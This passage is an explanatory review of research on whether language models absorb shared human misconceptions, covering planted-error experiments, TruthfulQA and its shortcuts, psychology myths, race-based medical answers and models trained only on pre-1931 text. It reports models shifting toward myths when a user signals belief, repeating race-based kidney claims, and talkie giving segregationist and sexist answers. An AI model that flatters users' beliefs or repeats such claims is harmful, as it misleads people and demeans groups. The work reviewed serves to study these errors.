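must be greater than zero. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time over both fields. If they write equally about both, so is the model. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, the model is right 78% of the time.

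The experiment is a weaker test of shared error than it appears. Abreu and colleagues present skill selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but their program seems to have drawn each expert's wrong facts separately. The non-experts were therefore wrong in different ways, and lowering the temperature could remove the errors that remained after selection. If they had all believed the same false thing, α would have needed to be higher. In the example with 50 specialists, it would have to exceed about 0.95 for the right answer to be more common than the false one.

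Skill selection should work well against popular misconceptions about technical subjects that few outsiders write about, and less well against those about diet or vaccines, which many outsiders write about. It also depends on the specialists being right. It would have reinforced the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes, because the biologists who wrote most about the subject believed that number.

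Skill generalization could in principle correct specialists too. In this test the model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, had to combine two facts known to different experts, such as to say which award the screenwriter of a film had received. It answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

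Researchers similarly revised the ratio of bacteria to human cells by combining the density of bacteria in the colon with the colon's volume. But the experts in this last experiment wrote nothing false, so it did not test whether a model would produce an answer it could derive over a wrong one repeated many times in its training data.

### Learning which kinds of source to follow

A model might also learn that some kinds of writer are more reliable than others, and apply this to subjects where it has seen few of the reliable kind. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, that let a model group them into a "persona" and predict what such a writer would say.

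Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with questions that many people answer wrongly. Fine-tuning it on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning it on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Fine-tuning it on ordinary trivia questions did not raise the share. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about the climate, so they infer that the training mostly changed which persona the model imitated.

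Part of the gain may simply come from the model learning to answer "no", because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, so some of the effect seems to carry over to these questions.

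The researchers also trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator in the equations had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. When a new author used the true meanings of three operators, the model predicted the true meaning of a fourth as well. In another version, each author was right about a different set of operators. The model trained on this version predicted a false answer from the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

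This second version is more worrying for shared error, because a model that bases its predictions about a writer on similar writers will also predict their shared mistakes. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in a field, so their results don't cover cases in which the experts are wrong.

Pretraining could teach a model to track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. However, these labels seem to mark events that the article itself describes as not having happened, rather than mistakes by the journalist.

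Ravfogel and colleagues' test on a real model is more convincing. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave the correct ending of a factual sentence 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. But in the simplified model they use to explain how this ability develops, the "true" answer is by definition the frequent one in the training data, so a mistake that most sources share would count as true.

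*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows that agreement with other text can determine which sources a model follows. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people. When a newspaper-style biography contradicted one written like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's version more probability 64% of the time. Against social media, the figure was 61%. They then added neutral text about other people that agreed with the novels nine times as often as with the newspapers. This reversed the preference, even for people the added text didn't mention.

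*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports a related effect, with random strings of letters in place of writing styles. One string marked statements that fitted the rest of the training data, and another marked statements that didn't. In later training, the model absorbed new statements more fully when they carried the first string than when they carried the second. The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

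A model with such habits can reject a misconception that is common in careless writing but rare in careful writing. It can also give extra weight to a mistake in textbooks, because they are formal, well spelled and usually agree with one another. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains conflicting facts, models tend to follow the more credible source, but repeating the less credible source's claim can change their choice.

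### Random errors against a coherent false rule

All of these mechanisms rely on counting answers or recognising sources. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch to test whether training favours the truth when right and wrong answers are equally common and look alike.

The main training sets contained 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one set the errors were random. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other set the errors followed a coherent false rule, meaning the same rule applied to every problem of a type, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

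Researchers often test a model's preference by checking whether it gives the correct answer more probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this test is unfair when errors vary. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. The correct answer beats every wrong answer easily, although the model has only reproduced an even split between right and wrong. The fairer measure is

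share = P(correct)/(P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers).

Here the possible wrong answers are all those the program generating the errors could have produced. In the set with random errors, there are on average 12 per problem. A model that copies the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share, random errors | Correct answer's share, coherent false rule | Pairs in which the correct answer beats one random error |
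|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer received 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, nine points more than its frequency alone would predict. A second training set with a different design gave 59.4%. When the errors followed the coherent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. With solutions of equal length, its share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

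Small models spread some probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured random errors. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a related set with no errors, the correct answer got only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. This effect could hide a small preference for the truth.

Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when the errors outnumbered them. With four different errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share was 36%, although it made up 20% of the training data. A coherent false rule, however, gained an advantage when it was common. When it appeared in 60% of solutions, the smallest models gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs.

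The difference was larger in the models' answers. The models with 86 million parameters, always choosing the most probable next character, solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the coherent false rule. At 12 million parameters, the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, even though the correct answer's share against random errors was below 50% at that size. Random errors split the probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most probable one with less than half of the total. A low temperature gives the same advantage in the example with three wrong answers.

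### An explanation that its author withdrew

Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. Learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to learning to store it compactly. A few correct rules describe thousands of correct solutions, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is about as compact as the correct one, so training would not favour either. If compression fully explained the results, training should favour the correct rules more strongly when the false rules are more complicated.

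Two experiments no longer seemed to confirm this when Krestnikov used a fairer measure, the correct answer's share. In one, the wrong solutions used between one and ten false rules, assigned to problems at random. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's success in pairs from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at 48%, and with ten rules it was 39%.

In the other, a single false rule added a number from a table of one to 64 entries to the result of a multiplication. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the one wrong answer in the training data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with every answer the table could produce. The models had spread probability across the possible wrong answers, and the usual test had counted this uncertainty as a preference for the truth. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that this preference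 grows as falsehoods become more complicated, and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

A later experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer it would see. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 54.9%. The share fell to 43.4% when one visible digit in the problem determined the choice. It was about 49% when the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. The results for random choice and the one-digit rule changed little in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

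This suggests that errors are harder to filter out when a model can predict them. However, a share below 50% could mean either that the model leaned towards the false answers or that it was less sure of the correct one, and Krestnikov can't tell which. The training sets for random and predictable choices also contained different problems. Even under the one-digit rule, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer that the rule selected.

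Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the true one. The table with a single entry amounts to adding the same number every time, which is as simple and consistent as a false rule can be. Yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. Perhaps correct multiplications elsewhere in the data counted against it, but Krestnikov's experiments don't test this or any other explanation.

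### From arithmetic to beliefs about the world

The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial models, which are far larger and trained further, and Krestnikov makes no claims about them. The nine-point advantage over random errors may also depend on the type of model, since one older design with 413 million parameters barely showed it. The lack of an advantage over a coherent false rule is more secure, because it held in nearly every test from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, as one would expect when the training score has no term for truth.

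Krestnikov tested ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and false copies in which one name consistently replaced another, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of true and false paragraphs, models gave the true version more probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The false versions were usually longer, which makes this test less exact than the mathematical ones, but the results show no sign that the models distinguished true paragraphs from false ones.

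Real errors are rarely that consistent. To move Paris to Japan consistently, a writer would also have to change the maps, the train times and the language of the street signs. People who share a mistake usually change one fact and leave related facts alone, so other true statements can contradict it. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, adding tasks that checked the false results against other calculations raised the correct answer's success rate on pairs to between 60% and 71%. This result comes only from the less reliable pairwise test, but it suggests that such contradictions, which the main experiments left out, can favor the correct answer.

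The mathematical training sets also contained no clues about who had written each solution. In real text, a model can use such clues to discount a careless source, or can give too much weight to a respected one. True and false claims also don't usually appear equally often in real text. For a long-lived scientific error, the false version may be nearly the only one in print, so a small tendency to favor true claims would make little difference.

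Whether training can expose a shared error therefore depends partly on whether the evidence against it has been written down. A model might have exposed the error in the old estimate of gut bacteria by combining it with the colon's volume, but most of the evidence against the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes was not in text.

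## Human misconceptions measured in current models

Experiments with planted errors use small models and invented facts. Researchers test whether widely used models repeat real human mistakes by asking them questions that people often get wrong. The best-known set of such questions is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021).

Lin and colleagues distinguish ordinary mistakes from imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. When they asked GPT-3 to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14,812 (the product is 152,643). Hardly anyone has written that answer, so a model that learned its training text better would make the mistake less often. GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. Many people have written this, so such a model might repeat it more often.

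### Questions chosen to catch GPT-3

Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracies. They began with questions they thought some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model first. GPT-3's low score was therefore partly a result of how they chose the questions.

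An answer was counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" was a truthful answer to any question. The largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored highest. Its answers were truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% were both truthful and informative.

Lin and colleagues' figures for human performance, 94% truthful answers and 87% both truthful and informative, come from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. They show that someone who looks the answers up can usually find them, but they don't measure how many people hold the misconceptions.

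### Why larger models did worse

With a standard prompt, GPT-3 became less truthful as it got larger:

| Parameters | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The larger models gave at least as many useful true answers as the smallest one. They differed mainly in giving false answers in place of uninformative ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

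The larger models might also have given false answers because of how the questions were worded, so Lin and colleagues tested for this. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. In another family of models, which had not been used to choose the questions, larger models were also less truthful. These results make imitation of human text the best explanation for many of the false answers, though some may still have come from other weaknesses in how the models handled meaning.

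The researchers also set the sampling temperature to zero, which is the least favourable setting for a question that most writers get wrong in the same way.

The trend soon reversed. Models with extra training on human preferences, better-filtered training text or access to a web browser did better, and among the largest of these, scores rose with size. Lin and colleagues extrapolated the trend for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human preferences, and calculated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as the largest GPT-3, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version of the test. They correctly expected actual progress to be faster.

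### Passing the test without reading the questions

Many developers used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because it is easy to mark. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner showed that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. One rule is to eliminate any option that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so the first must be wrong. Another rule is to pick the option least like the others, because several wrong options often say nearly the same thing.

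The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that nearly all models did better on this version than on the old one, and concludes that the models had probably not been exploiting the extra options. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with the five or six in the old version. But models' scores on the two versions were closely related, which is more reassuring.

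The new version also has a shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and number of negations. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation was by far the most useful feature. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This is partly unavoidable, because the right reply to a question that assumes a misconception is often "no".

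Namjoo and colleagues note that a small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 83%. Some of that score probably reflects real knowledge, which a classifier that only counts words and negations lacks. For example, anyone who knows that coughing can't stop a heart attack can pick the right answer without reading the question.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the shortcut, which left 476 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the shorter test as on the full one (a correlation of 0.915). The shortcut therefore seems to affect the meaning of a score more than the ranking of the models.

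Differences in style between TruthfulQA's true and false answers can do more harm when people use the dataset for training. Researchers trained classifiers to recognise true answers from the internal representations of nine language models, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style typical of a true one. With Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier trained on all 790 pairs chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, well below chance, apparently because it had learned to recognise a style of correction rather than truth. Training on a shorter set of pairs raised accuracy to 45.0%.

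### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the leading models had nearly solved the two-option version. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) tested seven models on it in English and in a Filipino translation that native speakers had checked.

| Model | English | Filipino |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% | 85.2% |
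| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.7% | 57.2% |

Much of the models' drop in accuracy in Filipino probably reflects their weaker command of the language. The largest drop, 30 percentage points, was on logical falsehoods, which depend more on understanding the question than on having read a correction. Accuracy fell by 22 points on myths and fairy tales, but by only seven on the main group of misconceptions and by less than three on superstitions. These results give only limited support to the idea that the models did worse because fewer people have debunked these misconceptions in Filipino.

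GPT-5 scored 97.7%, disagreeing with the answer key on 18 of 790 questions. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to check 100 of the original questions, the researcher disagreed with the key on seven, though some of those disagreements were probably the researcher's own mistakes. The best models now disagree with the key less often than a careful person did, so the test can hardly distinguish between these models. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, and models may have seen them in training.

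Public rankings can give a misleading impression of how well the best models do on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues mention a leaderboard on which Granite 3.3 8B, a small model, had the top score in May 2026, at 66.9%. Several models from 2025 had already scored over 95% on the two-option version of the benchmark.

Post-training accounts for part of the improvement since 2021. Evans, Chua and Lin report that base models, which have only been pretrained, do substantially worse on TruthfulQA than chat models that do about equally well on other tests. Pretraining has improved too. Among recent base models, larger ones no longer seem to do worse than smaller ones.

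### Fewer psychology myths than people

TruthfulQA's human score came from someone who could look things up. Comparing models' answers with what people ordinarily believe tells us more about whether models inherit those beliefs. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) makes this comparison using 50 statements that a 2009 book by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues sets out to debunk. They include the claims that we use only 10% of our brains, that handwriting reveals personality, and that stress is the primary cause of ulcers.

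Koopman and Zuccon told each model to answer "True" or "False" and then explain. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of the myths. The researchers compared these results with a 2024 study of psychology students, in which the figures were 63% and 51%. The 829 people in an earlier study believed 43% of the myths.

The models' answers depended on what else was in the prompt. The models generally accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe" and fewer with "I'm very sceptical of". Koopman and Zuccon also had the models write a passage for or against each myth and supplied that passage along with the question.

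| Model | Myths accepted with no passage | After a passage against the myth | After a passage for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |

Models usually accepted fewer myths after reading passages from ordinary web pages. With one passage from a web search for each statement, Llama 4 accepted no myths, although Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 10%.

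Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models had learned both sides. That is likely, but the passages don't prove it, because a fluent model can write an argument for a claim that was not in its training data. The results do show that a model that accepts few myths under a neutral prompt may accept more once a user supplies a persuasive text.

A more basic weakness of the test is that the correct answer to all 50 statements is "False", so a model that rejected every statement would get a perfect score. To distinguish knowledge from a tendency to answer "False", the researchers would have needed to include surprising statements that are true. A few items are also debatable. For example, whether "intelligence tests are biased against certain groups" is a myth depends on what "biased" means.

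### How debunking can outweigh belief

The models learned from human text, yet they accept fewer myths than people do. Koopman and Zuccon suggest, as one explanation, that the models were trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them. They couldn't check this because most developers don't disclose their training data.

A survey counts each person once, but training data can contain many passages by one person and none by another. Most people who think we use 10% of our brains never write it down because it seems too ordinary to mention, while those who know it is false have a reason to correct it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people believe a myth and one in a hundred of those believers writes a passage repeating it, which makes six passages. If ten psychologists each write two passages against it, 20 of the 26 passages, or 77%, reject a claim that 60% of people accept.

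The form of the question probably also helps. A famous myth after "true or false" looks like the start of a quiz or an article about misconceptions. The same model might repeat the myth in a short story or a self-help article, where nothing signals that a correction should follow. Later training also adds corrections, and Koopman and Zuccon can't separate the two causes with their results. They suggest training a fully open model, such as OLMo 2, on text with known amounts of support and refutation.

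This explanation may also account for the change in TruthfulQA scores. Each question in the benchmark came with a published source for the true answer, often a Wikipedia page and sometimes Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. The corrections were therefore available in 2021, and GPT-3's training data presumably included some of them. Later models are much better at giving the corrected answer when asked directly.

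### False memories in the Pythia models

Another approach is to measure the probability a model assigns to a false statement, instead of asking it questions. *Confidence Cartography* (Sanchez, 2026) did this with seven Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Sanchez gave each model a true and a false version of the same phrase and recorded the probability it assigned to each successive token.

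The false versions were shared false memories. For example, many people recall a line from *Star Wars* as "Luke, I am your father", but the actual line begins with "No". Sanchez compared the model's relative confidence in the false version with the share of people who held the false memory in a 2022 YouGov survey. The rank correlation was 0.718 for the one-billion-parameter model and 0.652 for two of the other models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the items in the same order.

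With only 13 items, a correlation of 0.718 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Having seven models to choose from also makes it easier to find one with a high correlation. The page for the accompanying software mentions nine items, but its correlation of 0.652 and p-value of 0.016 match 13, since nine items would give a p-value of about 0.06.

Even if the correlation is real, the models may not have learned the mistake from people who had made it. Sanchez's software also includes the name of the Berenstain Bears, which many people remember as "Berenstein". Names ending in "-stein" are much more common than names ending in "-stain", so both a reader and a model could arrive at the wrong spelling without having seen it. People also quote misremembered lines to correct them, which adds more copies of the false version to the training text.

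Sanchez interprets the models' confidence as a sign of how easily a belief spreads rather than whether it is true. But with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same method picked the true version in 88% of 25 pairs of medical claims. On a separate test of true and false statements, accuracy rose from 71% in the smallest model to 92% in the largest. For well-known misconceptions, the true version may appear in print more often than the false one.

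### Race in medical answers

Some errors were corrected too recently for the correction to dominate the written record. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. From 1999, widely used equations raised the estimate for Black patients by 16% to 21%, depending on the equation. The usual justification was that Black people have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list when their estimate is 20 or below, and the 16% adjustment raised an estimate of 18 to 21, above that threshold.

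In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation for estimating kidney function that does not include race. The earlier race adjustment reflected an average difference in the study data, so dropping it was partly a judgement about whether race should stand in for biology. The claim that muscle mass explained the difference had much weaker support than the difference itself.

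Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, about kidney function, lung capacity, skin thickness and similar subjects. All four models repeated race-based claims in some of their answers, and answers to the same question sometimes varied. ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended adjusting kidney function estimates for race by claiming that Black people have more muscle mass.

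This was a small test, with 45 answers per model, and much stronger models have since replaced all four. It is still a useful contrast with the psychology myths. In 2023, more than two decades of papers, textbooks and online calculators included the adjustment, while only about two years of text had been written since the recommendation to drop it. Most of the training data for some of the models also predated the change. However, the false claim about skin thickness has been criticized for longer, so the age of the correction can't explain every error.

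### What a list of known errors leaves out

To write a question about a misconception, a test writer has to know that the belief is wrong and have a source for the right answer. Nearly every question therefore covers an error that somebody has already corrected in writing. A model trained on that writing can learn the corrections. Its score is then a useful measure of how well it has learned them, but very weak evidence about errors that people still generally believe.

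Suppose a body of text contains 100 shared errors, and people have noticed and corrected 80 of them. A model that has learned the 80 corrections and the 20 remaining errors would get a perfect score on any test made from the 80 known errors. It would get the same score if 200 errors had gone unnoticed instead of 20.

Developers may widen this gap. Evans, Chua and Lin point out that developers can target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, when they train a model further after pretraining. This can directly remove the listed misconceptions, but people can't write training examples that correct errors they share.

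A poor score is more informative than a good one, because a model that repeats misconceptions whose corrections are well known is unlikely to do better on those nobody has corrected. Lin and colleagues similarly say that a poor score shows a lack of robustness, while a good score doesn't imply truthfulness in specialised fields.

Tests of this kind can mark a model's correct answer wrong. Lin and colleagues' standard for truth is close to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, which is sensible, but a mistake shared by scientists would end up in the answer key. The 2009 list of myths includes the claim that stress is the primary cause of ulcers, but in 1975 many doctors would have called that claim broadly correct. A test written in 1950 that asked how many chromosomes humans have would have had 48 in its answer key and marked the correct answer, 46, wrong.

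## Models trained only on old text

Researchers train a historical language model only on text written before a chosen year. That text contains mistakes that nobody had corrected yet, but we now know the right answers. In tests of present-day misconceptions, by contrast, the model's training data may already include the corrections. Training data from before 1931 could include the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes, and even Theophilus Painter's remark that the best cells showed only 46, but not the 1956 paper that corrected the number.

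Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute for training a model only on text from before then. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare the current model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, so they leave later text out of the training data.

### Building a model from old books

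In April 2026, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) announced the largest model trained only on old text that its developers knew of. The model's training text stops at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses the last full year before the First World War as the cutoff for its model, TypewriterLM. Economic historians in Zurich built Ranke-4B, and Michael Hla built GPT-1900 for a project called Machina Mirabilis. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

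| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from books in Harvard's library | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | Before 1900 |

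Levine and his co-authors also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two were similar on basic language and number skills.

All of talkie's text came from physical pages, so the quality of the text depends on the software that transcribed the scans. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Most transcription errors presumably differ from page to page, so they slow learning without teaching the model any particular falsehood. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into transcriptions of old pages.

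### Leaks from later years

Temporal leakage occurs when text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. When Levine and colleagues asked a version of talkie who was US president in 1936 and which laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. It gave his term as 1933 to 1937 and got two of the laws' dates wrong, so its training data may have included only scraps of text from his first term. The 13-billion-parameter version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

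Later text can leak into the training data when a new edition of an old book adds an introduction or footnotes, or when a library catalogue has the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that came out over many years. The catalogue gave only the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Göttlich wrote on Hacker News (2025) that Ranke-4B's developers drop documents from sources with doubtful dates, and use the latest date when a document has several possible ones.

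Luo and colleagues tested several historical models for leaks of later text by asking them about 1,744 events, and a modern model graded the answers. The instruction-tuned talkie correctly described and dated 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff and none from after it. The corresponding figures for TypewriterLM were 6.2% and 0.1%. When the correct year wasn't required, talkie correctly described 0.9% of later events, or about nine.

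These figures are weaker evidence against leakage than they appear. A model that recalls only 6% of the events before its cutoff would probably fail to recall most of what had leaked. And talkie scored zero on the stricter test even though Levine and colleagues had found that it knew about events after 1930.

Another check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events. If a model gives probability p̂(x) to a description x that is b bytes long (a byte is about one letter), its surprise is

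−log₂ p̂(x)/b

bits per byte. For talkie, the average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM's surprise also rose around its cutoff, while that of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. So the cutoffs are largely real. But this is an average over many events, which can hide a few leaked facts, and neither test would detect leaked opinions. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values may have leaked too.

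### Modern judges and modern instructions

Later views can also enter after pretraining. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this training makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After it, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists.

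A modern judge could affect errors in the same way. If Claude gave low marks to answers now known to be false, training would make talkie less likely to repeat some of its period's mistakes, even though no modern text was added to its pretraining data. The effect may be small, because Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions. Still, talkie's conversational answers are weaker evidence about inherited error than the probabilities from the version without this training.

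Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's instruction data. Each answer could use only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with these answers. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write more questions, and kept 287,860 pairs after a language model had filtered them for quality. The rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but a modern model still had some influence on which old statements became examples. GPT-1900's conversational version had much less protection, since its developer trained it on answers that modern models had written freely.

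### Old beliefs in the models' answers

A very small model can inherit a period's errors. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a model with 17.7 million parameters whose training text stops at 1543, the year Copernicus published his theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. Its output places the Earth at the centre of the universe and describes illness as an imbalance of bodily fluids. The model can't sustain an argument for a whole paragraph, but it can reproduce these conclusions without one because they appear many times in its training text.

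The best-documented answers from talkie concern the future and social questions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports its answer that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though with a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. The article also reports a prediction that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026, although the fastest liners were already quicker in 1930.

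This prediction and other answers seem to come from an earlier period. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, by a historian who tested talkie before its release, describes asking it 100 times what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. In one conversation it named James Buchanan as the current president and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him. If asked what causes cholera, talkie might therefore answer bad air, as many doctors did in the 1850s, although medicine had corrected that error well before 1930. A wrong answer counts as a shared error of 1930 only if it also matches what experts were writing then.

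Talkie's answers about race and sex can be openly bigoted. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked it whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It said it would not, and that "Black and white should be kept separate." It also described women as intellectually inferior to men.

The claim about women's intelligence is false. The demand for segregation is mainly a moral judgement, although talkie's answer supported it with a factual claim that the contact would harm the child. Both views probably came from the training text, but that doesn't mean nearly everyone in 1930 held them.

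Polay and colleagues, who work in history and computer science, object to presenting such answers as the voice of 1930. The training text seems to include only printed English, so it probably overrepresents wealthy white men. Much of what other people wrote was never printed, and most digitized handwritten records have not been transcribed. Res Obscura found a similar slant when asking 70 instances of talkie about themselves. Most of the self-descriptions were of men, many were of people living in London, and the occupations included physician, journalist and gentleman. A false belief that dominates this material may have been common only among people whose writing was printed.

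The critics also want the developers to release the training data, which would let other researchers check whether it contained a particular false claim. Their call for more safeguards is harder to reconcile with research on inherited error. The developers added a second model that hides offensive answers behind a warning, but training talkie itself not to give such answers would remove the evidence that it had learned them. The developers could keep an unaltered version for research and offer the public a more cautious one with better historical explanations.

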